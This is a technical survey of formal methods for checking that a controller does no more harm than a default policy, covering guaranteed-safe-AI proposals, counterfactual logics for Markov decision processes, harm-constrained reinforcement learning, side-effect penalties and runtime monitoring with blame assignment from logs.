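Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to verify AI systems much as engineers verify circuits. Halpern is one of the authors. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model;
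- a *verifier*, which computes or bounds that value.

An appendix presents the causal definition of harm as "an appealing starting point" for such a specification. The value could be, for example, the probability that the policy causes no harm.

The appendix simplifies causation to the but-for test and notes that the actual definition is more complicated. A verifier that applied the but-for test literally would approve the drone's attack. The full definition needs a world model that supports contingencies, but the formal version of the proposal requires only that the model give the possible probabilities of the next state and observation for each state and action. The example of the two treatments shows that these probabilities do not determine harm unless the state includes hidden factors such as the patient's allergies. Some of the world models that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest are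 probabilistic causal models, which could include these factors and the equations.

Somebody would also have to supply the utility of every outcome for everyone affected, a default for each context, and the list of alternative actions. In the car example, a manufacturer who leaves "alert the driver" off the list can correctly prove that steering into the fence does no strict harm, even though adding that action can make the same behaviour a violation. If an action affects several people, the specification also needs a rule for combining their harms. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding them up, with a penalty if an identifiable group suffers disproportionately.

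Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can fully satisfy, but a system may be unable to satisfy a ban on all harm. If the car can only hit the fence or do nothing, and the default is that Bob is unhurt, both actions harm him. A ban on strict harm permits hitting the fence, but it leaves the officer with the spy no permissible choice, since the man's death counts as strict harm whether or not he gives the order. In the drowning case, the ban would require a hopeless rescue attempt. A requirement to do no worse than a default action can always be satisfied, because the default action itself meets it.

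Harm is also hard to compute. Deciding whether an action was harmful is as hard as checking an actual cause under the modified definition. Richens and colleagues also point out that the causal definition can't handle their own model of drug doses, where both the dose and the outcome are continuous. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for an exhaustive search. That may be true of a model of one accident, but a world model for a general-purpose AI system would be far larger. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves describe applying the definition to a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

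## Checking that a controller does no more harm than a default policy

A requirement to do no more harm than a default policy compares two runs of the same system. The controller chooses the actions in one run, and the default policy, such as braking, chooses them in the other. An engineer can check this requirement for every run of a model before any accident occurs. The simplest version depends only on whether a run has failed, not on how bad the failure is.

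### Two runs with the same inputs

Suppose the model is deterministic, and a run that has failed once counts as failed from then on. The requirement is that, for every sequence of inputs and at every step, if the controlled run has failed, the default run with the same inputs has failed too. In HyperLTL, with π for a controlled trace and π′ for a default trace:

for all π and π′, if *always* (the inputs on π equal the inputs on π′), then *always* (failed on π implies failed on π′).

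In the following example, a pedestrian steps onto the road at step 2.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the road | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Controlled car has failed | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Braking car has failed | no | no | no | no | no |

These five steps refute the requirement, whatever happens later, so the requirement is a 2-safety property. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) defines this as a property whose violation two finite runs can show.

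A weaker requirement is that if the controlled run ever fails, the default run also fails at some point. The table doesn't refute this, because the braking car might still fail at step 50. No finite pair of runs can refute it, because that would require showing that the default run never fails. The requirement also accepts a controller that crashes at once where braking would have led to a crash an hour later. A possible compromise is to add a deadline, such as requiring the default run to fail at most ten steps after the controlled one. A finite pair of runs can then refute the requirement.

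### Running both copies side by side

The check uses a model that contains two copies of the system. Both start in the same state and read the same inputs, but the controller acts in one copy and the default policy in the other. A state of the combined model is a pair of states, and a pair is bad if only the controlled copy has failed. The requirement holds exactly when the model can't reach a bad pair. If the model is finite, an ordinary model checker can decide this. When a bad pair is reachable, the path to it shows the inputs and both runs.

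For a system with 1,000 states, the combined model has up to a million pairs of states. Checking the weaker requirement instead means searching the same model for a reachable loop that consists only of bad pairs.

This technique is called self-composition. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) shows that the order in which the copies step affects how hard the proof is. This matters for programs, where one copy may run a loop more times than the other. If a controller acts at fixed intervals, its copies can move in lockstep.

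The inputs must be events that neither policy can influence. If a pedestrian jumps back when she sees a car braking, her jump isn't an input, so the model has to include how she reacts. Otherwise the check would compare the two policies as if she moved the same way under both.

### When both policies fail one time in ten

When the system includes random events, the requirement becomes a limit on the probability that the run under the controller fails while the run under the default policy does not. Suppose the controller and the default policy each fail with probability 0.1.

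| How the noise acts | Both fail | Only the controller fails | Only the default fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail on the same noise | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| They fail independently | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| They never fail together | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Black ice that makes any car slide would produce the first row, and separate sensor faults would produce the second. The third could occur if a gust from the left pushes one car off the road and a gust from the right pushes the other off.

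A Markov decision process gives only the probability of each outcome for each action, so it is the same in all three cases. If the controller fails with probability p and the default with probability q, the probability that only the controller fails can be anything from max(0, p − q) to min(p, 1 − q). If p is greater than q, the transition probabilities therefore prove that the controller sometimes does harm. They prove that it never does only if the controller never fails or the default always does. In all other cases, the model also has to specify how the noise acts on both policies.

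### A logic for "what if we had braked?"

*Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes* (Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti, 2025) introduces PCFTL, a logic that can express such questions. It extends the probabilistic logic PCTL* with the operator I@t.P≥p(φ), which means that if intervention I had taken place t steps ago, under the same random factors, φ would have held with probability at least p. An intervention typically replaces the policy. If I is "brake instead", then I@20.P≥0.99(no collision within 20 steps) means that braking from 20 steps ago would have avoided a collision with probability at least 0.99. With t = 0, the operator concerns only the future, and without an intervention it is the usual probability operator. Another operator compares two interventions by subtracting one probability from the other.

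PCFTL evaluates a formula on one observed run. To estimate how often the controller fails when the default would have been safe, one can sample the controller's failing runs, average the probability that the default would have been safe on each, and multiply that average by the controller's failure probability. In the three rows above, the average is 0, 0.9 and 1. Kazemi and colleagues note that logics for probabilistic hyperproperties can compare probabilities under two policies but do not support these counterfactuals.

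Sometimes we can work out the noise from the run. In an example by Kazemi and colleagues, a robot's next position is its current position plus its action plus noise. The robot starts at (0, 0) and must avoid any point whose first coordinate is at least 1 and whose second is at least 2.

| Step | Action | Position reached | Noise | Alternative action | Position it would have reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
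| 1 | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.75) | (−0.3, 0.25) | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.25) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (1.3, 2.1) | (0.5, 0.35) | (−0.4, −0.2) | (0.9, 1.4) |

The noise equals the new position minus both the old position and the action. With the same noise, the robot would have stayed safe under the alternative actions.

This doesn't work for a Markov decision process, because many values of the noise could have led to the same next state. PCFTL therefore assumes a noise model called Gumbel-max. At each step, this model draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for every possible next state, adds it to the logarithm of that state's probability, and moves to the state with the highest total. This reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the method keeps only draws that would have produced the observed run and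 applies them to the other policy.

Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome changes only if the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. Kazemi and colleagues illustrate this with an unreliable light switch. The action "switch" changes the light's state with probability 0.9, and "do nothing" changes it with probability 0.1. The light was on, nobody touched the switch, and the light went off. They ask whether it would have gone off if somebody had pressed the switch.

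| Noise model | Probability that the light would have gone off |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1 |
| Separate, independent noise for each action | 0.9 |
| A fault that reverses the command one time in ten | 0 |

The last two models are not from the paper. All three have the same transition probabilities. Gumbel-max gives the most natural result if one knows nothing about the switch, but an engineer who knows that the wiring sometimes reverses commands should use the last model.

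### How much the noise model matters

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) computes the range of counterfactual probabilities over all noise models that fit a given process. In one example, a system moved from state 0 to state 1, and the question is whether it would have moved to state 2 if it had been in state 1 instead. The ordinary probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 is 0.6. The counterfactual probability is 0.65 under the Gumbel-max model, but it ranges from 0 to 1 over all the models that fit.

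To narrow such ranges, they assume counterfactual stability and a second condition, counterfactual monotonicity. Under this second condition, the observed outcome can't become less likely in the counterfactual, and an outcome that was possible but didn't occur can't become more likely. Gumbel-max violates it by raising the probability of state 2, which was possible but didn't occur, from 0.6 to 0.65. Under both assumptions, that probability can only be 0.6. The assumptions are plausible for many systems, but transition data can't confirm them, and the switch that reverses commands violates both.

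Computing the range directly is impractical because the noise must have one possible value for every way of assigning a next state to each pair of state and action. With ten states and four actions, there are 10^40 such assignments. Lally and colleagues derive formulas that avoid this computation, and their method ran 4 to 251 times faster than Gumbel-max.

Engineers often have to estimate the transition probabilities too. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the formulas to probabilities known only within an interval. The new bounds cover every process within the intervals and every noise model that meets the two assumptions. Without the assumptions, the bounds are often 0 to 1, and their width compounds over a long run.

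### What the PCFTL experiments test

Model checking is decidable for PCFTL, but Kazemi and colleagues implemented a statistical method that samples runs until there is enough evidence for a verdict. The method handles formulas that have time limits and no nested counterfactuals.

The first test used a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal within ten steps and avoid an unsafe region. With probability 0.1, the environment moved the agent somewhere it did not intend to go. On runs of a deliberately poor policy, the method found that an optimal policy would have succeeded more often, and that switching to it one step later would have helped less.

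The second test used four tasks on 6 × 6 grids from the MiniGrid benchmark. The method accepted the claim that a policy trained for 10 million steps completed each task with probability at least 0.9. It rejected the same claim for a policy trained for 200 steps, applied counterfactually to the first policy's runs. Each decision took 25 to 125 samples. The two policies differed so much that the test gives little evidence of how well the method separates similar ones, which would need more samples.

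The settings also allowed up to about a 20% chance of accepting a policy whose true probability of success was 0.88 or lower. That chance is too high for a safety argument, although more samples would reduce it.

### Training a rover and a tractor-trailer against a braking policy

Engineers can also use the comparison to train a controller. In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy by trial and error to maximise a reward, and engineers often add a penalty for breaking safety constraints. But if a vehicle starts where a collision is unavoidable, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and a penalty that grows until the constraint is satisfied makes training unstable. To avoid this, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, penalise only violations that a default policy would have prevented or made less severe. They believe theirs is the first use of counterfactual harm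 in constrained reinforcement learning.

They compare three constraints:

- **On average:** over all starting states and all noise, the expected violation is no greater than under the default policy.
- **Per state:** the same holds from every state that the trained policy visits.
- **Per noise realisation:** from every state it visits, the trained policy does no worse than the default would have done under the same noise.

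A policy can meet the average constraint by crashing on dry roads, where braking is safe, as often as it avoids the crashes that braking would cause on wet roads. The per-state constraint rules out such a policy. All three table rows with failure probabilities of 0.1 would satisfy the per-state constraint, but only the row in which both policies fail together satisfies the constraint on each noise realisation.

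In the first simulation, a rover drove through a U-shaped corridor on a surface with uncertain friction. The default policy was to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the centre, which could not avoid a violation from half of the starting states. In the second simulation, a tractor had to park a trailer. The default was to brake without changing the wheel angle, which failed from 22% of the starting states. Each constraint had two variants, one penalising violations by their size and the other penalising all violations equally.

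Vaskov and colleagues tested each trained policy from 20,000 random starting states. Among the starts that are safe under the default policy, recall is the share in which the trained policy also stayed safe, and success is the share in which it reached the goal safely. Harm is the probability that the trained policy does worse than the default, which includes making an unavoidable collision more severe.

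| Constraint | Penalty for | Rover: recall | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Trailer: recall | Trailer: success | Trailer: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average | size | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| On average | occurrence | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Per state | size | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Per state | occurrence | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
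| Per noise realisation | size | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Per noise realisation | occurrence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

Four policies were trained without a default policy and only from starts at rest. Their harm probabilities were 0.05 to 0.10 on the rover and 0.16 to 0.20 on the trailer.

The constraint on each noise realisation gave the lowest harm in both simulations, when it penalised the size of harm for the trailer and its occurrence for the rover. Penalising occurrence worked less well for the trailer because the policy could avoid harm only by braking at exactly the maximum rate, which it rarely did during training. For the rover, penalising size was no better than the per-state constraint. The results support comparing under the same noise, but the choice of penalty mattered about as much.

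The training method also only approximates the constraint. It simulates the default policy under the same noise for five steps (2.5 seconds) on the rover and four steps on the trailer, then relies on a learned estimate of how the default would have done after that. The extra computation increased training time by 5% for the rover and 25% for the trailer.

These figures measure how trained policies performed, but they don't prove how the policies will behave in every run. The constraint required zero harm, but the best policies did harm with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.11. Even a policy with no observed harm could be unsafe. If a harmful case arises once in 100,000 starts, there is an 82% chance that 20,000 random starts will miss it. A proof would require a check like the one with two copies, on a model that covers every possible start and all the noise.

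### When nobody can observe the noise

A simulator can replay the same noise with a different policy, but a hospital can't give the same patient two treatments under identical circumstances. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) trains policies from recorded data instead. It defines an action's harm rate as the probability that a patient's outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference action. Training maximises the outcome minus β times the harm rate, where β sets how strongly the policy avoids harm.

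Recorded data can't show how one patient's two outcomes are related, so Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ between them. If both outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the action, r′ and σ′ are those for the reference, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the action's mean is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 24% for ρ = 0, 16% for ρ = 0.5 and 0 for ρ = 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

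They tested the method on monthly records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over five years, with four combinations of drugs. The table shows the results for β = 5.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Trained without regard to harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Trained to avoid harm, ρ = 0 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Trained to avoid harm, ρ = 0.5 | 5.085 | 0.109 |
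| Trained to avoid harm, ρ = 1 | 5.246 | 0.113 |

Avoiding harm reduced the harm rate by 58% to 70% and the outcome by 13% to 16%. However, the paper reports a harm rate of 0.268 for the second policy under all three values of ρ, although by the formula the rate should change with ρ. Presumably ρ varied only in training, so the results do not show how uncertain the harm rates are.

The definition also compares only the immediate outcomes of the two actions. If a drug helps this month and causes damage next year, the damage lowers the policy's total outcome but doesn't count as harm.

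### Where the default run should start

The two-copy check starts both runs at the beginning, but the default can also start from the controller's current state. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 120 metres from a wall, and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. The controller accelerates to 30 m/s by the time the wall is 60 metres away, and stopping would now take 90 metres. The crash is a violation if the default brakes from the beginning, because that run stops in time, but not if the default brakes from the current state, because then both runs hit the wall.

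The same problem arises in research on side effects, which are unintended changes an agent makes to its surroundings. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. Once the vase is falling, it will break even if the agent does nothing more, so comparing the agent's next action with inaction from the current state shows no effect. The usual remedy is to simulate inaction into the future both with and without the latest action, which detects the effect at the step when the agent lets go of the vase.

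But this remedy handles some cases badly. In another of their examples, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent incurs a penalty for opening the door, since inaction from then on would break the vase. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, because a broken vase is now the default, so the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the default from the start, where the agent stays at home and the vase survives.

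Starting the default run from the beginning also has a weakness. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If training penalises every difference from inaction, the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt once it has the reward. A requirement that counts only failures gives no such reason, but it still permits the behaviour because the vase also breaks in the default run. Similarly, if braking would not have prevented a collision, a car that avoids it could cause any number of later collisions without violating the requirement.

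Starting the default from every state that the controller visits, and comparing the whole of the remaining runs, solves both problems.

| Default starts from | Car speeds up until braking can't help | Car escapes one collision, then causes another |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | violation | no violation |
| The state just before the crash | no violation | no violation |
| Every state visited | violation | violation |

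This also handles the door correctly. The agent may open it but must close it in time, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home. The two-copy check only needs an additional starting pair for each state the controller can reach before it fails, with both copies in that state. The constraint that Vaskov and colleagues place on each noise realisation also has this form, apart from its approximations.

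Many systems still compare the controller with the default policy only from the current state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does so to avoid penalising the same effect repeatedly and to ensure that inaction has no penalty. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that simulating inaction into the future catches delayed effects only if the simulation runs long enough.

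### When the default is too weak

If the default policy always fails, every controller meets the requirement. When the default fails often, the requirement allows many failures that a better policy could avoid. In the trailer simulation, the trained policies sometimes stayed safe where braking did not, and the requirement would have allowed a collision in those cases. Vaskov and colleagues write that such cases would have been less common if the default had included evasive steering.

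Doing nothing is often a poor default for a system that is already in control. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller stops acting. A controller that never acts is also unsafe if it took over from a human driver while the car was moving. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests "following the road" as a better default, but says this policy is hard to define independently of the task. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues called the design of safe defaults for continuous control an open problem.

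The right default also depends on what the comparison is for. Krakovna and colleagues want the default to represent what would happen anyway, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. That suits a cleaning robot, which can leave a room as it found it. A vehicle should be compared with a careful driver, so its default has to be a competent policy. Richens and colleagues let the person asking about harm choose the default. A doctor who withholds a treatment that the guidelines require does no harm compared with giving no treatment, but may do harm compared with giving the required one.

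Comparing the controller with every alternative removes the need to choose a default. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2022) describes strategies that may violate the specification only if every other strategy would also have violated it in the same situation. Such a strategy can't pass the check merely because the default is weak, but it may not exist. For example, if a car has to swerve left or right before a pedestrian decides which way to run, each choice is wrong for one of her decisions.

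## What a single recorded run can show

The two-copy check, done before a system goes into use, covers every run of the model. After a failure, an investigator may have only a log of what happened, or one log for each component. How much the investigator can conclude from these logs depends on what else they know about the system.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor is a program that reads a system's events as they occur and compares them with a specification. It sees only a finite part of the run, so it needs three verdicts, which Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, define as follows:

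- **yes**, if every possible continuation satisfies the specification;
- **no**, if every possible continuation violates it;
- **unknown**, otherwise.

The verdict for "eventually grant" is "unknown" until the first grant and "yes" from then on. It is never "no", because a grant could still come. The verdict for "infinitely often grant" is always "unknown".

Under the most common definition, a property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle it. Some properties are monitorable only on certain runs. Suppose a property requires a run either to start with a and later contain b, or to start with c and contain d infinitely often. If the run starts with a, the monitor reports "yes" as soon as b occurs, but if it starts with c, the monitor reports "unknown" forever. Ferrando and Cardoso propose monitors that detect when they can no longer reach a verdict and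 stop, which frees memory and computing power on devices such as inspection robots.

### Why one run cannot settle a causal claim

Suppose a log shows a request at step 0 and a grant at step 1. The request caused the grant if the system gives grants only on request, but not if it gives them regardless of requests. Both systems can produce this log, and the proof that causation is not a trace property likewise relies on two systems that share a run. A longer log doesn't help, because it would still fit systems of both types. Without a model, the verdict can be "no" if the request or the grant did not occur, but it stays "unknown" if both occurred.

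Observing several runs helps check some requirements. For example, two runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs refute observational determinism, although no number of runs can confirm it.

Requirements of the form "for every run there is another" are harder to check from observed runs. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, give the example of initial-state opacity. For every run, there must be a run that starts in a public state and looks the same to someone who sees only public information. Observed runs can't establish a "yes" or "no" verdict, because a later run might match one that has no match yet, or might lack a match itself. Finkbeiner and Siber's universal "would" has the same form, since it requires a threshold for every trace that satisfies the antecedent.

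The number of runs the monitor will see also matters. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) proves that deciding whether a HyperLTL formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete if the number of runs is fixed or has a known limit. If runs may arrive forever, the paper proves this only for formulas without alternating quantifiers. Neither this paper, the work of Chalupa and colleagues, nor the other work described below determines which causal or counterfactual properties are monitorable.

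### Adding a model of the system

A model of the whole system supplies the runs missing from the log. Finkbeiner and Siber's algorithm can then answer any question in their counterfactual logic with "yes" or "no". But it needs a lasso-shaped trace, and a log is finite, so the investigator has to assume how the run would have continued, for example with the last step repeating forever. If different plausible continuations give different answers, the verdict is still "unknown".

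The log may also omit some signals. In *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues use a model that includes possible faults to work out which faults contributed to a violation. In one of their examples, a room has an emergency lamp and three ordinary lamps that share a switch, so a broken switch turns off all three.

| Requirement | What the sensors show | Relevant faults |
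|---|---|---|
| If the switch is on, lamps 1 and 2 are on | of the three lamps, only lamp 2 is on | lamp 1 |
| If the switch is on, lamps 1 and 2 are on | the switch is on and all three lamps are off | the switch, lamp 1 or lamp 2 |
| The emergency lamp is on | the switch is on and the room is dark | the emergency lamp |
| The emergency lamp is on | the switch is on and the room is lit | unknown whether there is a violation |

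In the first row, lamp 3 must be broken too, but its fault is irrelevant. To test this, the method removes the fault from the model, drops any observation that conflicts with the change, and checks whether the violation still follows. Lamp 1 would still be off if lamp 3 worked. The method does most of the computation in advance, so at runtime it only has to insert the sensor readings. But as published, it describes a system at a single moment, not over a run.

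### Replacing a component's log

Investigators often don't know how a supplier's component works inside, but they may have its specification and its log. Gössler and Le Métayer introduced a method for this situation in *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality*. The method identifies the parts of the logs that the component's failure could have affected and replaces them with every possible correct continuation. If all the resulting runs satisfy the requirement, the component's failure was a cause.

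*Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) adapts the method to systems where timing matters. In its example, three processes share a resource and avoid conflicts by using it at different times, each for at most one time unit.

| Process | May take the resource | Took it at | Released it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | by time 1 | 1 | 2 |
| P2 | between times 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
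| P3 | at time 7 or later | 6 | 7 |

P2 and P3 were both early. P2 took the resource at time 2, just before P1 released it, so two processes held it at once.

To test whether P2 was to blame, the method cuts P2's log just before its mistaken access at time 2. It cuts each of the other logs at the point where that log becomes incompatible with a correct P2, which here is also time 2. Changing only the access time in P2's log from 2 to 3 would leave an access at time 2 in the resource's log that no process made, and no run could produce such a set of logs. After the cuts, the method continues the run with every component behaving correctly. P1 releases the resource at time 2, P2 uses it at some point between times 3 and 5, and P3 takes it at time 7 or later. No two processes hold it at once, so P2's failure was a cause.

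To test P3, the method cuts the logs at time 6. The conflict at time 2 remains, so P3's failure was not a cause.

Cutting the logs also helps with backup causes. If P3 had taken the resource at time 4, it could have collided with a correct P2. But the cut at time 2 removes P3's mistake as well, so P2 still gets the blame for the collision that actually happened.

Gössler and Aştefănoaei turn the test into a model-checking problem for timed automata and apply it to models of a pacemaker and a chemical reactor.

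### An infusion pump with several faults

In the United States, hospitals must report device failures that harm patients to the Food and Drug Administration. This motivated Wang, Ayoub and colleagues (2013), in *A Causality Analysis Framework for Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, to study a pump that gives a dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button. They consider faults in three software tasks:

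- the *forwarder* passes messages to the other two tasks;
- the *motor controller* runs the pump for nine seconds after each request;
- the *alarm controller* sounds an alarm and stops the motor if the drug reservoir is empty.

The log records each message between tasks and when it occurred. To test a set of suspected tasks, the method reconstructs the runs that could have followed from the same inputs. In these runs, suspected tasks and tasks without faults follow their specifications, while any other faulty task keeps its recorded outputs. The set is a *contributory cause* if at least one reconstructed run satisfies the requirement, and a *main contributory cause* if all of them do. If only some do, the specifications are too loose to give a clear yes or no.

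| What the log shows | Faulty tasks | Smallest cause |
|---|---|---|
| The forwarder never passes on the patient's request | forwarder | forwarder |
| The forwarder does not pass on the request, and the alarm controller ignores an empty reservoir | forwarder, alarm controller | both together |
| The forwarder passes on the request as "reservoir empty", and the alarm controller reacts too late | forwarder, alarm controller | forwarder |
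| The alarm controller ignores an empty reservoir, and the motor controller never stops the motor | alarm controller, motor controller | alarm controller |

Wang and colleagues proved the result in the third row by hand, although they designed the method for use with a solver. The row also shows a weakness. The alarm controller is faulty but not suspected, so the reconstructed run keeps its recorded "stop" command even though no message triggers it any more. That command would stop the motor about a second into the nine-second dose, but the formula still counts the run as correct because it requires a "stop" about nine seconds after the start and does not forbid an earlier one.

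Gössler and Aştefănoaei object more generally that this method doesn't systematically account for how the logs depend on each other. As a result, there may be no reconstructed runs. It is then trivially true that all of them satisfy the requirement, and the method identifies the wrong component as a cause. Gössler and Aştefănoaei cut the logs in a way that is meant to prevent this.

*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) looks for causes among individual program actions in order to assign accountability. Its definition treats a log as the sequence of visible actions and considers each thread's actions separately. A *projected prefix* of a log keeps the first few actions of every thread, but it may cut the threads at different points and order actions from different threads differently than the log does. The definition requires the programs as well as the log, and it classifies each proposed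 set of actions as either a cause or not a cause.

### Running the system again

If neither a model nor specifications are available, it may still be possible to run the system again. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, study what a monitor can learn from repeated runs. One example requires that a server never be able to both receive a query and close the connection at the same point. A single run shows only one of these actions at that point. Two runs from the same starting state, one beginning with a query and the other with the connection closing, together refute the requirement.

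Repeated runs may not be enough if the server is nondeterministic. Suppose that receiving a query must never leave the server in a state where both answering it and allocating more memory are possible. One run shows "receive, answer" and another "receive, allocate". These runs refute the requirement only if receiving a query always leads to the same state. Otherwise, the server may have been in a different state each time. Achilleos and colleagues also show how to calculate the number of runs needed from the formula's structure.

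The same approach can answer a simple causal question, whether the grant would have happened without the request. If the arbiter is deterministic, the investigator can restore its initial state and replay the inputs with the request removed. If the effect is "grant at step 1", two steps of the replay are enough to answer the but-for test "yes" or "no". If the effect is *eventually* grant, a grant in the replay shows that the original grant did not depend on the request. If the replay has produced no grant, the verdict stays "unknown", because one might still come. Testing a contingency would also require a way to override the arbiter's outputs.

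### Simulating the default policy alongside the real system

A car crash can't be repeated under the same conditions, but a monitor can construct the run it needs for comparison. Chalupa and colleagues add *generators* to specifications. A generator takes the observed runs so far and returns a set of constructed runs. For opacity, it could return every run that might start in a public state. If an observed run matches none of these, the verdict is "no". The monitor still can't give the verdict "yes", because the next observed run might not have a match.

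A constructed run doesn't have to be one the system can produce. In one example, Chalupa and colleagues compare simultaneous operations on shared data with the same operations done one after another. So a generator could, in principle, also supply the runs that contingencies require.

To check that a car does no more harm than braking would, the generator can be a simulator that receives the same inputs as the real car and always brakes. If failures count as permanent, as in the two-copy check, the verdicts for the current run are:

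- **no**, if the real car has failed and the simulated one has not;
- **yes**, if the simulated car has failed and the real one did not fail before it;
- **unknown**, as long as neither has failed.

A "no" also refutes the requirement for the controller as a whole, but a "yes" covers only this run.

These verdicts are only as reliable as the simulator. If the road's friction is uncertain, the simulator can return one braking run for each plausible value. The verdict "no" is justified only if the real car has failed and none of the simulated ones has. Chalupa and colleagues prove a general rule for replacing observed runs with constructed ones. For a "yes" to be reliable, a generator used for "for every run" must include all the system's runs, and one used for "there is a run" must include only runs of the system. For a "no", these conditions are swapped. They tested their monitors on security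 and concurrency requirements, but not on a default policy. In those tests, generators also sped up the detection of some violations.

### When the log contains errors

The methods based on component logs assume that the logs are accurate. Wang and colleagues warn that if events are missing, a faulty component may look correct and another may get the blame. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) introduces a logic for studying such errors. It covers four kinds of error in the observed events: an event may appear twice, go missing, swap places with its neighbour or turn into a different event. In practice, messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and drones lose telemetry.

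Their logic can express whether an observation still determines the answer when such errors are possible. Suppose a log shows a grant. The verdict on *eventually* grant is still "yes" if events may have been repeated, lost or swapped, but it is "unknown" if one event may have been recorded as another, because the grant may not have happened.

In the example with three processes, swapping two log entries can change the result. The resource's log shows P2 taking the resource immediately before P1 releases it. If the log may have these entries in the wrong order, P1 could have released the resource first, leaving no collision to blame on P2. A verdict is reliable only if it holds for every run that could have produced the log. Allowing for more errors adds possible runs, so it can change a "yes" or "no" to "unknown", but never the reverse.
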